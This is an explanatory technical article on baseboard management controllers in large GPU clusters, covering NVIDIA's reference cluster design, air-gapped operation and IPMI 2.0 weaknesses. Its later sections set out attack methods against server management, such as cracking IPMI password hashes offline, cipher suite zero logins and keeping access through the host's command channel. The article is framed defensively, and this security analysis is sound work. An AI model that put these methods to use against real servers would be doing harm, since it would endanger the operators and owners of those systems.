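# Baseboard management controllers and remote fleet management in large GPU clusters

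## What a baseboard management controller does and why GPU clusters depend on it

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's motherboard that monitors and controls the server, even when the server is off. Operators can log in to the BMC over a network to turn the server on, read its temperatures, see its screen, type on its keyboard and replace its software. Engineers call this out-of-band management because it uses the BMC and a separate network instead of the host (the server's main processors and operating system). In-band management uses software that runs on the host, so it works only while the host does. Nearly every server has a BMC. In a cluster of thousands of GPU servers, the machines that train and run large AI models, BMCs let operators manage the hardware remotely, but this remote control also makes BMCs attractive to attackers.

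Suppose one such server, an NVIDIA DGX with eight GPUs, hangs. Its operating system no longer responds, so the operator on duty in another city cannot log in to the host. She can still log in to the BMC, which has its own address and web page on the management network that connects the BMCs to the operators' control servers. On the DGX B300, according to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*, that page shows readings for voltages, fan speeds, power supplies, and processor and memory temperatures. It also has several logs and, for each GPU, the number of retired pages, blocks of memory that the GPU has stopped using after errors.

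The readings look normal, so she opens the remote console, which shows her the server's screen and passes on her keystrokes. NVIDIA's *Connecting to DGX H100/H200* compares this to having a monitor and keyboard on the front of the machine. The screen has frozen on an error, so she chooses a hard reset from the power menu. The BMC keeps running during the reset, so she can watch the server start again from its first screen.

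A server may start, then stop halfway because the operating system on its disk is corrupt. NVIDIA's *Reimaging the System* describes a remote procedure for this. The administrator selects an installation image on her own computer, and the BMC presents the file to the server as if it were a disc in a drive. After a reset, the server boots from the image and installs a fresh operating system. The local alternative is to bring a USB stick or DVD to the machine.

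*Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, by NVIDIA's offensive security team, explains that operators of very large sites, or sites that staff cannot easily enter, rely on BMCs to monitor hardware, change firmware (software that a device keeps on its own chips) and recover machines. GPU clusters also contain far more BMCs than older kinds of cluster. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company that is the world's biggest BMC supplier according to Taipei Times (2024), counts 71 of them in a rack of NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 system. A rack of servers with the H100, a GPU two generations older, has 15, as Taipei Times (2025) reported. The GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in such racks would have nearly 99,000 BMCs, almost one per GPU. The number has probably grown partly because components other than the main boards now have BMCs too. For instance,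 NVIDIA publishes separate BMC software for its BlueField network cards.

### A computer that runs before the host and after it

*Lights Out*, HD Moore's slides from a 2026 security audit, treats the BMC as a separate machine with its own processor, memory, flash storage, operating system and user accounts. The operating system is usually Linux, but HPE, which calls its BMCs iLO, uses a real-time system called INTEGRITY on iLO 4. A BMC's hardware is modest compared with the host's. ASPEED's AST2700 chip has four small Arm cores for its main work, up from two in the previous chip, according to ServeTheHome.

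The BMC runs on a different power circuit from the host. A server's main circuit feeds the host and comes on with the power button, while its auxiliary circuit is live whenever the server has mains power. The BMC, its memory and its flash storage run on the auxiliary circuit. When a technician plugs in a new server, the BMC therefore boots first, and its login services are reachable before any of the host's firmware has run. The BMC stays up when the host shuts down and stops only when the mains power is cut. Some vendors document ways to read the registers of the host's processors (their innermost storage cells) while the host is off.

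Reinstalling the host's operating system does not change the BMC, which matters a great deal for security. The reinstall writes to the host's disk, while the BMC's firmware, settings and accounts are on a different chip. The operator in the example therefore still had the same BMC firmware, settings and accounts after her reinstall, and would have had them even if she had swapped the disks.

### How the host and the BMC control each other

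Several internal connections join the BMC to the rest of the server, and control runs along them in both directions.

| Connection | What passes over it | Direction of control |
|---|---|---|
| In-band command channel | Commands from programs on the host, including ones that create BMC accounts, set passwords or load BMC firmware | Host over BMC |
| Memory bridges in some ASPEED chips | Reads and writes anywhere in the BMC's memory | Host over BMC |
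| Virtual USB and video | The host's screen, going out to the operator; keystrokes and boot disks, coming in | BMC over host |
| PCIe, the bus for expansion cards | Direct reads and writes of the host's memory, on some models | BMC over host |
| Sensor and component buses | Temperatures, power, errors and inventory; on some servers, limits on processor power | BMC over components, which supply data that the BMC must interpret |

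Administrators can use the in-band command channel for routine tasks. NVIDIA's instructions for giving a DGX B300's BMC a fixed network address, for example, include a method that runs from the host's command line. The channel requires administrator rights on the host but no BMC password. Rapid7's *A Penetration Tester's Guide to IPMI and BMCs* explains that an intruder with those rights can use the channel to add a BMC account and so keep access to the server. OpenBMC, the open-source BMC firmware that large cloud operators use, gives every command from this channel full administrator privilege. It has a filter that restricts the commands, but operators have to turn it on.

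The memory bridges are a publicly disclosed vulnerability, CVE-2019-6260, from January 2019. ASPEED built them into its AST2400 and AST2500 chips and shipped them enabled, so software with administrator rights on the host could read or rewrite the memory in which the BMC's operating system was running. The BMC's firmware can fix this by switching the bridges off. Affected parts kept shipping for years after the disclosure.

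An attacker who controls the BMC can also attack the host from it, using the same virtual USB and video features that the operator used to reinstall her server, without needing another flaw. In a test, NVIDIA's security team took over a BMC, used its remote console to change how the host started up, and got a command line on the host without a host password. Secure Boot, which checks the software that runs at start-up, was off on that machine. It might not have helped much, since the team also found that it could turn Secure Boot off through the BMC by writing to the chip that holds the host's firmware settings. Rapid7 reasonably compares access to the BMC to physical access to the server.

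PCIe access varies more between BMCs. On HPE's iLO 4, the BMC can read and write a 16-megabyte window of the host's memory without a login, and the host's operating system cannot detect it. In 2019, researchers used this access to recover the encryption keys from a host that the NotPetya malware had locked. This is harder on boards with ASPEED chips, and the host can block it with settings that restrict which devices can read or write its memory.

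The BMC uses the sensor and component buses to collect data from processors, memory modules, power supplies, network cards and the board that holds the GPUs. Nothing on the main component bus authenticates the parts, and each part sends the BMC a description of itself and states how long that description is. Moore is concerned that a counterfeit network card, or a genuine one with compromised firmware, could send a malformed description that the BMC mishandles.

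None of this traffic crosses the management network, so firewalls there cannot filter it. An intruder on the host may be able to get into the BMC, and from there onto the management network, even without a route to that network from outside.

### IPMI, Redfish and the suppliers behind them

A large operator buys servers from several makers, so the control servers need a standard way to address all the BMCs. The older standard is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), which Intel, Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Dell first published in 1998. The specification that Intel hosts covers monitoring of temperatures, voltages and fans, remote resets and power control, logs, inventory, and alerts that the hardware can send without software on the host. In March 2001, Intel announced version 1.5, which opened the way to remote management (Intel, 2001). Intel and the same partners followed on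 18 February 2004 with version 2.0, which added new authentication and encryption methods and "Serial over LAN", which carries the host's text console across a network (Intel, 2004).

IPMI 2.0 was the last version of the standard. Its login procedure sends a hash of the password, which is a scrambled form of it, before callers have proved their identity, so an attacker can test guesses against the hash. In Intel's *A Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters* (2020), the four companies announced that they planned no further updates and encouraged equipment vendors and IT managers to consider a more modern alternative, such as Redfish.

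DMTF, an industry standards organisation, released Redfish 1.0 on 4 August 2015 (DMTF, 2015). Dell, HP, Intel, Lenovo, Microsoft and Supermicro were among the companies that led the work. Redfish works like other web services, so system administrators can use the tools they already have for websites. Each item that the BMC manages, such as a fan, a power supply or a user account, has a web address on the BMC. A script fetches that address to read the item's state as structured text, and sends changes in the same way. DMTF (2025) reported two Redfish releases in 2025, the later of which added eight schemas, the formal descriptions of the kinds of equipment and data that Redfish covers.

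However, NVIDIA's list of network ports on the DGX B300 still includes IPMI (port 623) alongside Redfish (port 443).

A few suppliers provide the chips and firmware behind both standards. ASPEED dominates the market for BMC chips. Its newer rivals include Axiado, whose BMC card can run either OpenBMC or MegaRAC, according to a ServeTheHome trade show report. MegaRAC is BMC firmware that American Megatrends (AMI) sells to many server makers, and NVIDIA has used AMI's firmware in its own systems. Moore lists Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and H3C among the companies that build on OpenBMC. HPE maintains its own firmware for iLO. A server's brand therefore doesn't reliably show whose code its BMC runs, and one programming mistake can affect servers from several brands.

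### Dedicated and shared ports

Server makers give a BMC network access in one of two ways. With a dedicated port, the BMC has its own network socket, cabled to its own port on a switch. Administrators can put that switch port on the management network and write rules for it alone, such as allowing only the control servers to connect.

With a shared port, the BMC has no network socket of its own. It uses the host's network card through an internal link called NC-SI, and the card sorts incoming traffic between the two by hardware address and VLAN (a label that divides one physical network into several logical ones). Because the BMC and the host share one cable and one switch port, firewall rules written for the server also apply to the BMC. If those rules let office staff open web pages on the server's part of the network, the staff may also be able to open the BMC's login page.

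The board's designer, rather than the network team, often decides years in advance whether a BMC has its own network port or shares one with the host. Because the same BMC chip supports both arrangements, an administrator can sometimes switch a server from one to the other with a single IPMI command. A network diagram that shows every BMC on its own cable may therefore be wrong for some servers. The command requires full administrator privilege on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco machines, but only the lower "operator" level on Huawei machines. Both arrangements can also include a direct network link between host and BMC inside the chassis, which passes through no switch.

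NVIDIA's DGX H100 and H200 have a dedicated BMC port, which NVIDIA recommends connecting to an isolated management network, or to a separate VLAN if no such network exists. For remote access, for example to a machine in someone else's data centre, NVIDIA recommends using a VPN server or another method that keeps the BMC isolated from the internet.

### Three degrees of separation

Who can reach a BMC depends on how the management network connects to everything else, not just on cabling.

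A BMC is *internet-reachable* if anyone on the public internet can open a connection to it. NVIDIA's security team advises operators never to allow this, but Moore's 2026 scan found more than 82,000 internet-reachable BMCs, excluding decoys set up to attract attackers.

A BMC is *behind a gateway* if it sits on a separate network that outsiders can enter only through a controlled point, such as a VPN server or a firewall with a short list of permitted connections. NVIDIA recommends this arrangement, and the operator in the example needed something like it to work from another city. Traffic can also leave through a gateway. In Cisco's set-up procedure for its UCS C845A M8 server, the installer checks that the BMC can reach the internet, then uses the BMC's management network to connect the machine to Intersight, Cisco's cloud management service. A BMC set up this way exchanges data with an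 outside company even if it has a dedicated port and a separate network.

A BMC is *air-gapped* if no network connection joins its management network to an outside network. Operators then have to work from inside the isolated area and move files in or out by other means, such as on a hand-carried disk.

Air-gapping would remove a remote attacker's direct route to the BMCs, but it would also stop the operator from fixing her server from another city. She could still fix it from a control room inside the air gap if someone had brought in the installation image. It is less clear how an air-gapped site would update firmware on tens of thousands of devices, send a vendor the telemetry it wants (measurements that machines report automatically), or get help from the vendor's engineers when local staff cannot fix a fault. Can operators run a large GPU fleet with no outside connection, and if not,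 which of these functions need one?

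## NVIDIA's reference design for managing a GPU cluster

NVIDIA publishes a reference design for large GPU clusters, the DGX SuperPOD, and sells Mission Control, the software that manages them. Together they show where a real cluster connects to the outside, because NVIDIA documents details ranging from the switches in each rack to the order in which administrators turn on the machines. Customers own and run the hardware themselves, in their own data centre or in rented space, so they can choose which of these connections to keep.

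The version in NVIDIA (2025) uses GB200 NVL72 racks. Each rack has 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, which are thin servers, each with four GPUs and its own operating system. Eight racks make a "scalable unit", and a cluster can grow to 128 racks (9,216 GPUs) or more. GB300 racks have the same layout with newer GPUs. For the next generation, Rubin, NVIDIA's May 2026 index of SuperPOD designs had only one design, which uses the DGX Rubin NVL8, a server with eight GPUs. Mission Control also supports the Vera Rubin NVL72, which fills a whole rack, but the index had no design for it.

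### The networks

The GB200 design has five networks.

| Network | What it carries | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | Traffic between the 72 GPUs in one rack | Nine switch trays inside the rack |
| Compute | Traffic between GPUs in different racks | InfiniBand switches |
| Storage | Training data and saved copies of models in training | Ethernet switches |
| In-band | Operating system installation, user logins, job scheduling, internet access | The same Ethernet switches as storage |
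| Out-of-band | Traffic to and from BMCs, power equipment and the management ports of switches | Small Ethernet switches of its own, then the shared ones |

NVIDIA's out-of-band network is the management network. The Rubin NVL8 design has all of these networks except NVLink, according to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*.

NVIDIA wants to physically isolate the management network from the cluster's users, but the GB200 design does this only as far as the first switch. Each BMC has a cable to a small switch that carries only management traffic. A GB300 rack has two of these switches, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*. The small switches connect to the same pair of large switches as the storage and in-band networks. There, management traffic travels in a VXLAN, a virtual network that shares cables and switches with other traffic. A mistake in the switch configuration, or an intruder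 who can change it, could therefore connect the management network to the others. The Rubin NVL8 design adds a pair of large switches for management traffic, which probably reduces the risk. However, NVIDIA still describes the storage, in-band and management networks as sharing "a common physical network".

The management network also connects to the customer's network. In the GB200 design, the switches at the cluster's edge advertise routes for the in-band and management networks to the customer's routers. A computer on the customer's office network could then send traffic to a BMC unless a firewall blocked it, and the NVIDIA reference architecture does not include rules for that firewall. The Rubin NVL8 design gives the management network its own link to the customer's network so that administrators can still get in when the main link fails. In the previous section's terms, the BMCs in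 both designs are behind a gateway at best.

GB200 clusters also have an outside connection to the building management system, which runs the data centre's cooling and power. NVIDIA added it because the racks use liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. The customer provides the link, and the cluster's edge switches announce routes for this network too. An operator who wants to isolate the cluster therefore has to consider the building management network as well as the office network.

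### The control servers

In NVIDIA's Rubin NVL8 design, ten servers in four groups control the cluster. NVIDIA's *Management Servers* lists them and the networks that each one joins. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to installing Mission Control 2.3 has the same four groups for GB200 and GB300 racks.

| Group | Number | What they run | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head nodes | 2 | Base Command Manager, which installs operating systems, updates firmware, controls power and checks health | In-band and management |
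| Administrators' service servers | 3 | Monitoring and automated recovery | In-band and management |
| Users' service servers | 3 | Run:ai, which shares GPUs among users' jobs | In-band and storage |
| Login servers | 2 | Slurm, which queues and schedules users' jobs | In-band and storage |

The five servers on both the in-band and management networks are the head nodes and the administrators' service servers. The head nodes have more control because they run Base Command Manager, which can turn off, reflash or reinstall any machine in the cluster. They work as a pair so that one can take over if the other fails, and the active one holds an address on each network. In some set-ups, administrators can open a compute tray's BMC page only through a head node. An intruder who controlled a head node would have the same access as the administrators without exploiting a flaw in any BMC.

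The table doesn't show that every control server, including the login servers, also has a BMC, which NVIDIA connects to the management network. A user who gained administrator rights on a login server might therefore reach the management network through the in-band command channel and the server's BMC. Operators can limit the damage by configuring the management switches so that BMCs can communicate with the control servers but not with each other.

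### One rack from delivery to service

Administrators start work on a new rack before it has power. The factory tests the rack and supplies an inventory file. According to NVIDIA's *Automated Rack Import Process*, a tool combines this file with the cabling plan and the site's details, then creates a record for every compute tray, switch tray and power shelf. Base Command Manager imports the records, which pair each BMC's hardware address with a network address.

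Later steps alternate between the BMC and the host. The table draws mainly on NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Power On and Bring Up* and *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process*.

| Step | Route | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | BMC | The BMCs start and get their addresses. The administrator checks from a head node that she can read each machine's power state. |
| NVLink switches | BMC, then the switch's operating system | The head node sets up the switches that join the rack's GPUs. |
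| Power-on | BMC | The administrator turns on one compute tray, then the other 17 once it works. |
| Installation | Host | Each tray starts over the network and installs its operating system from a head node. |
| Network check | Host | The administrator logs in to the trays and checks their network connections. |
| BMC firmware | BMC | The head node sends new firmware to the BMC, then cuts and restores the tray's standby power. |
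| GPU board firmware | BMC, with the host running | The head node sends a second package through the BMC, then cuts and restores standby power again. |
| Network card firmware | Host | The administrator copies the file to the host and installs it from there. |

The administrator turns on the NVLink switches before the compute trays because the trays need to detect the switches at startup. If she turned on the trays first, she would have to restart them all.

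The head nodes still control the compute trays' operating systems after the first installation. Every time a compute tray starts, it checks over the network for changes to its system image and installs them before the operating system loads, according to NVIDIA's *System Control and Configuration*. If nothing has changed, it starts from its own disk. Administrators can therefore update thousands of machines by editing one image, and so could an intruder on a head node.

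Administrators cannot update all of a tray's firmware through its BMC alone. The GPU firmware package arrives through the BMC, but NVIDIA tells administrators to have the host's operating system running during that update. Updating also interrupts the tray's work, because the administrator has to turn off the host and cycle the standby power, which powers the BMC, between the BMC package and the GPU board package. The BMC has too little memory to hold both. The administrator can cycle the power remotely, but the BMC is then unreachable for several minutes. In NVIDIA's sample output, the BMC update took 13 minutes for one tray. Base Command Manager can update many trays at once, so updating a rack of 18 trays does not take 18 times as long.

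Base Command Manager needs a BMC username and password for this work. NVIDIA tells administrators to store one set for the whole category of compute trays, because the trays all ship with the same default password. A shared password is practical for thousands of machines, but anyone who steals it can log in to every compute tray's BMC. Operators could reduce this risk by giving each rack its own category and password, though they would have more passwords to manage.

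Before a rack goes into service, administrators run acceptance tests. NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* includes a test of whether the head nodes can reach the BMC networks.

Later maintenance also uses both the operating systems and the BMCs. To restart a rack fully, according to NVIDIA's *Rack Reboot Sequence*, the administrator shuts down the compute trays and NVLink switches from their own operating systems, then cuts the power at the shelves. She waits at least three minutes for the capacitors in the power supplies to discharge. When the power returns, she gives the BMCs at least two minutes to start and the switches at least two more. She then turns on each of the 18 compute trays through its BMC, so nobody has to press the power buttons by hand, and checks from the host that all the GPU links work.

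### Several controllers in one server

A compute tray has more than one management controller. The tray's BMC manages the motherboard and has a port on the management network. The GPU board has a hardware management controller (HMC) with its own firmware. Each BlueField card, a network card with its own processor and operating system, also has a BMC.

These extra controllers may explain the 71 BMCs that ASPEED counts in a GB300 rack. Lenovo lists one BlueField card per compute tray in its GB300 racks, which would make three controllers per tray and 54 in the 18 trays. One for each of the nine switch trays and eight power shelves would bring the total to 71. ASPEED may count differently, but the match is probably not a coincidence. The DGX GB200 has two BlueField cards per tray, so it would have four controllers in each.

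To update the GPU board, administrators send the package to the tray BMC's address, and the BMC passes it to the HMC. The BlueField card's BMC, by contrast, has its own connection to the management network, its own login and its own default password, which NVIDIA tells administrators to change first. The card's BMC can restart the card, read its temperature and power use, and load new software onto it. For large data centres, NVIDIA's *Types and Methods of Updating BlueField Software Image* recommends updating the cards through their BMCs.

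Each controller adds firmware that the operator has to track. NVIDIA's sample firmware inventory for one GB200 tray has 33 entries, including separate ones for the tray's BMC and the HMC. Six are for external roots of trust, small chips that check another chip's firmware before it runs. NVIDIA's *Overview* of rack firmware updates shows that the tray BMC's firmware and the HMC's firmware also ship in separate packages, so an administrator who installs only the BMC package leaves the GPU board on its old firmware.

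A 2025 case from AMD shows why that matters. AMD's MI300X accelerators have a GPU-side controller called the Satellite Management Controller, which runs OpenBMC and accepts Redfish commands. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) covers three flaws in it, all of which come from poor checking of the commands it receives:

- CVE-2024-21936 (high severity) and CVE-2024-21927 (medium) let an attacker crash and reset the controller's services, so that it may stop working for a time.
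- CVE-2024-21935 (medium) lets an attacker delete files from the controller's storage, which can corrupt its data.

All three flaws require a privileged login, so they are more useful to an intruder who already has access than to one trying to gain it. They affect Supermicro's AS-8125GS-TNMR2 server and are fixed in version 24.12 of the GPU firmware bundle. Supermicro lists the server's motherboard firmware as not affected, so updating only that firmware would not have fixed them.

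GPU-side controllers also interest AI governance researchers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes hardware that would let AI developers prove claims about how they use their computing power. One option is to replace an existing part, such as the network card or the HMC, with a version that monitors the accelerator's work. The paper calls for an open-source design so that outsiders can check it for backdoors, which is important for a part with this much access.

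### A BMC on a replaceable card

On many servers, replacing the BMC means replacing the whole motherboard. In NVL72 racks, the tray's BMC is on a separate card. Lenovo lists one such card in each GB300 compute tray, with the management network port. The standard format for these cards is the datacenter-ready secure control module (DC-SCM), from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs. A DC-SCM plugs into the motherboard through a standard connector and has the BMC, the memory chips that hold its firmware and usually a security chip that checks the firmware.

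With a replaceable card, a technician can replace a failed BMC in minutes. A large operator can also use one card design in servers from several makers, and so run the same BMC firmware on all of them.

When a BMC card is removed from a server, its accounts, settings and logs go with it. If the site uses a shared password, a faulty card returned to the supplier may still hold that password. A spare card arrives with whatever firmware the supplier last installed, so staff should check it before connecting it to the management network. Both problems are harder for an isolated site, which has to control what physically enters and leaves.

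### Telemetry and automated recovery

Mission Control collects telemetry in-band and out-of-band. The main in-band tool is NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which runs on the host and reads GPU use, memory, temperature, errors and other data through the GPU driver. Administrators turn on a companion program, the DCGM exporter, in the compute trays' system image. NVIDIA also has them add a count of XID errors, the codes the GPU driver logs when something goes wrong.

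The head nodes collect out-of-band telemetry from the BMCs and other devices over the management network. GB300 racks also have sensors that detect coolant leaks in each tray and in the rack. The NVLink switches run their own telemetry service.

Having both DCGM and BMC data helps administrators find the cause of a fault. If a tray's DCGM data stops but its BMC still reports normal power and temperatures, the operating system has probably crashed and a reset may fix it. If the BMC has also stopped reporting, a power failure or broken network connection is more likely, and someone may have to visit the rack.

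The head nodes gather telemetry from every machine, according to NVIDIA's *Overview* of the SuperPOD's features. Standard open-source programs store and display it. NVIDIA's software list for Mission Control 1.2.1 includes Prometheus for measurements, Loki for logs and Grafana for charts. All of these can run inside the cluster, so basic monitoring does not need an outside connection. A separate service called Fleet Intelligence sends health data to NVIDIA's cloud.

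Mission Control can also act on the data automatically. Its Autonomous Recovery Engine has two parts, which NVIDIA installs separately. Autonomous Hardware Recovery tests and repairs machines, and Autonomous Job Recovery restarts interrupted jobs. When a machine fails, the software detects the fault, moves the work to healthy machines, and restarts the failed processes from the last valid checkpoint, a saved copy of the job's progress, as NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Software* explains. NVIDIA promises "no data loss or rework", which seems too strong, since a restarted job has to repeat whatever it did after the checkpoint.

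NVIDIA also advertises recovery that is ten times faster and needs no manual work, but does not give a baseline. Faster recovery is plausible because software can notice a failure at night sooner than a person can, but a technician still has to replace broken parts.

Automated recovery makes false telemetry a security risk. Base Command Manager monitors for leaks and responds to them, and health checks can trigger actions under NVIDIA's preset rules. An attacker who could fake a leak reading or a GPU error might therefore be able to take healthy machines out of service without logging in to Mission Control. An operator could require a person's approval before the software shuts down more than a few machines at once, though that would slow the response to a real leak.

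### Running Mission Control without internet access

Most Mission Control sites are air-gapped, according to NVIDIA's *Pre-Deployment Checklist*, and NVIDIA's installation guides default to the offline method. Mission Control 2.3 was the first release to support air-gapped installation of its Kubernetes-based services, which run in containers on the control servers.

To install the software at an isolated site, an administrator first runs a tool called nmc-airgap on a machine with internet access. The tool reads a list of the required software, downloads everything on it and packs it into a bundle, which the administrator carries to the site, for example on a disk. There, the tool recalculates each file's checksum, a short code that changes if the file does, and compares it with the value in the bundle, according to NVIDIA's *Downloading NMC Artifacts with nmc-airgap and Helper Scripts*.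 The administrator then loads the software into a private registry, which is a local store of containers, and sets the cluster's machines to fetch from it instead of from NVIDIA's public registry. According to NVIDIA's *Installation Overview*, the cluster then needs no outbound internet access during or after installation.

The checksum test catches files that were damaged in transit. It is less effective against deliberate tampering because the correct checksums are in the same bundle as the files, so someone who could change a file on the disk could also change its checksum. A cautious site would send the checksums by a different route or compute them on a second machine.

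The bundle contains only part of what the site needs. NVIDIA's *Overview and prerequisites* makes the private registry the customer's responsibility, and the site has to bring in several other items separately:

- The software for Autonomous Hardware Recovery, which a separate script downloads, takes up about 130 GB. The script has to run on a machine with the same type of processor as the head node, and preferably the same operating system version.
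- Licensed customers download the hardware diagnostic programs from another NVIDIA site. The main package for NetQ, NVIDIA's network monitoring software, is also a separate download.
- The Base Command Manager installer comes in two versions, for x86 and Arm processors, and GB200 and GB300 sites with both kinds of machine need both.
- The site also needs the operating system images, NVIDIA's switch firmware, and firmware for the control servers from makers such as Dell or Supermicro.

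Licences can also work offline. For Base Command Manager, the administrator can create a certificate signing request, a file that identifies the installation. She takes it to an internet-connected machine, gets a signed licence and brings it back. The licence for the software that manages the InfiniBand network depends on the hardware address of the appliance it runs on, so the site will probably need a new licence if it replaces the appliance.

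NVIDIA describes downloading the software "once" and then doing everything inside the data centre, but this applies only to a single release. Compute trays and switches need periodic firmware updates, and security fixes will also need new software, so someone will have to download new releases and bring them into the data centre for as long as the cluster runs.

### What the design leaves to the operator

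NVIDIA uses "air-gapped" to mean that a site has no outbound internet access, which is looser than having no connection to outside networks. The NVIDIA checklist that describes most sites as air-gapped also includes a step for staff to test their remote access before they travel, whether that is a VPN, a jump host (a server that people log in to on the way to others) or a "crash cart" (a trolley with a screen and keyboard that someone wheels to the machine). A site with a crash cart could be fully air-gapped, but a site with a VPN can be reached from outside through a gateway, and an attacker who steals a VPN login may be able to follow the same path as the administrators. NVIDIA's description is therefore weak evidence that most sites could run with no outside connection.

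An isolated site can also be exposed through the people who enter it. For GB200 and GB300 clusters, NVIDIA strongly recommends that its own deployment team install Mission Control. A site that accepts this advice has to decide what equipment the engineers may bring in and take away.

The air-gap tool only moves data into the air-gapped network. Its four commands download the bundle, check the list of software, preview the download and verify the files after the transfer. None of them exports the logs or diagnostic results that NVIDIA's engineers would need to help with a fault from outside. The tool's instructions also don't include scanning the disk for malware.

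NVIDIA's offline support varies by product. In November 2026, NVIDIA listed the air-gap tool for B200, B300, GB200 and GB300 systems, but not for the Rubin generation. Power Reservation Steering, a Mission Control power management feature, has no offline instructions, so NVIDIA refers administrators to the instructions for connected sites.

In this design, most daily management can stay inside the cluster. The head nodes can turn machines on, install operating systems, send firmware and collect telemetry without contacting NVIDIA, if someone has already brought in the files. An operator who wants full isolation still has to close the routes to the office network, control the link to the building's cooling and power systems, and find a safe way to bring in updates and send out fault data.

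## IPMI 2.0: a login protocol that gives out password hashes

The IPMI 2.0 login, which GPU servers such as the DGX B300 still support, gives callers a hash of an account's password before they prove who they are. The security researcher Dan Farmer published the flaw in 2013. *CVE-2013-4786 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), traces it to the IPMI specification itself.

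### The login exchange

The login procedure, RAKP (RMCP+ Authenticated Key-Exchange Protocol), has four numbered messages, which follow two that open the session.

| Message | Sender | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Open Session Request | Caller | Its session number, and the algorithms and privilege level it wants |
| Open Session Response | BMC | Its own session number |
| RAKP message 1 | Caller | A random number and a username |
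| RAKP message 2 | BMC | Its own random number, its permanent identifier, and a code computed with the account's password |
| RAKP message 3 | Caller | Another code, computed with the same password |
| RAKP message 4 | BMC | A final code, computed with a key for this session only |

The codes are HMACs, which are computed from a secret key and a message. Anyone who has the same key and message gets the same code. In RAKP message 2, the key is the account's password. OpenBMC's source code and Moore's slides show that the message consists of the two session numbers, the two random numbers, the BMC's identifier, the privilege level and the username. The caller already has all of these, so the password is the only unknown.

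An attacker can therefore stop after RAKP message 2. On their own computer, they guess a password, compute the HMAC and compare it with the BMC's. If the two match, the guess is correct. The BMC records no failed logins because the attacker never sends RAKP message 3, so an account lockout doesn't help. The attacker needs a valid username, since some BMCs refuse invented ones, but many server makers use the same published username on every machine.

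According to a comment in OpenBMC's source code, in a copy hosted by Raptor Computing Systems, each side in IPMI 2.0 challenges the other, unlike in version 1.5, and both must answer correctly before the session starts. The BMC therefore sends a code, which lets the administrator's computer check that it has reached the real BMC and not an impostor. One side has to answer first, and in IPMI 2.0 that is the BMC. If the administrator's computer went first, an impostor BMC could collect its code and guess the password from it. That would probably be a smaller problem, because an impostor has to wait for an administrator to connect, while a real BMC answers anyone at any time. Cryptographers had been publishing password protocols that avoid both problems since the early 1990s, but IPMI 2.0 does not use one.

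The random numbers do give some protection. They change with every login, so an attacker can't compute a table of hashes in advance and has to attack each captured hash separately.

### Why the BMC has to store recoverable passwords

A BMC that supports IPMI 2.0 can't store only a one-way hash of each password, as a well-designed website does, because it needs the password itself as the key for the HMAC. A thief who copies the website's database still has to guess the passwords. The BMC can encrypt its stored passwords, but the decryption key must be somewhere on the same board.

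How much damage a thief can do depends on where the vendor puts that key, as Moore found:

- OpenBMC derives the key from a file stored beside the passwords. Someone who copies one BMC's storage can decrypt every account on that BMC.
- Supermicro compiles a single key into its firmware. Anyone can extract it from the public firmware file and decrypt the passwords from any BMC in that firmware family.
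- Lenovo keeps a different key for each board in a security chip, so extracting one key exposes one board.

Some vendors have stored passwords unencrypted. Kumar (2014), in *BMC Vulnerability Exposes Admin Password of 32,000 Servers in Plaintext*, reported that a flaw in Supermicro BMCs let people read administrator passwords over the internet. If a BMC stores passwords in a recoverable form, someone could also read a site's shared password from a discarded BMC card.

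### Two weaknesses that operators can switch off

Farmer's 2013 work covered two other ways into a BMC. One is cipher suite zero. IPMI 2.0 numbers its combinations of security algorithms, called cipher suites, and suite zero has no authentication. If a BMC accepts it, anyone with a valid username can log in with any password. Rapid7 found it on HP, Dell and Supermicro BMCs. A 2013 post on the NANOG network operators' mailing list identifies the Dell and HP cases as CVE-2013-4783 and CVE-2013-4784, both with the maximum severity of 10.

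The other weakness is that many BMCs shipped with an account whose name and password were both blank. This account could be awkward to use directly, but an intruder could use it to reset a named account's password, then log in to the BMC's other services as that user.

Cipher suite zero and empty logins are both configuration settings, so operators can turn them off, and many have. In Moore's 2026 internet scan, 40,634 hosts answered IPMI. About half still listed cipher suite zero as available, but only 697 (1.7% of all hosts that answered) completed a session with it. Empty logins worked on 7,614 (18.7%).

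A BMC that follows the standard has to send the hash in RAKP message 2, so operators can't turn off that step alone. Farmer's *File under... et tu, IPMI 2.0 specification?* (2013) recommended keeping BMCs behind firewalls and blocking UDP port 623, which IPMI uses. Dell calls the flaw "an inherent problem with the specification" in an advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). Operators can stop the leak completely only by turning off IPMI over the network, where the BMC allows that.

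Some vendors have added their own login methods to avoid sending the hash, according to Farmer's later update, *In Which I Savagely Impugn the Honor and Monoculture of IPMI*. Farmer didn't know whether these methods worked because the vendors had not published them. Vendors' own login code has problems too. In September 2026, Moore's company, runZero, disclosed new ways to bypass OpenBMC's IPMI login.

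### What Lava found on the public internet

According to BTW Media, Lava, a data centre security company, reported in July 2026 that 36,872 BMCs on the public internet had answered IPMI requests on 6 May, and that 24,650 of them (66.9%) had sent at least one password hash.

Lava then tried common passwords against the hashes. For 6,240 BMCs, the hash for an account with an empty username matched a weak password. For 2,340, the hash for a named account such as ADMIN or root matched a password from a public list, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). Lava judged about a third of all the hashes recoverable. Techzine's *Old IPMI vulnerability affects over 24,000 servers* overstated the evidence when it described the 6,240 as BMCs that "accepted a blank username during login". A match shows that a password would probably work, but the researchers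 stopped before logging in, according to BTW Media.

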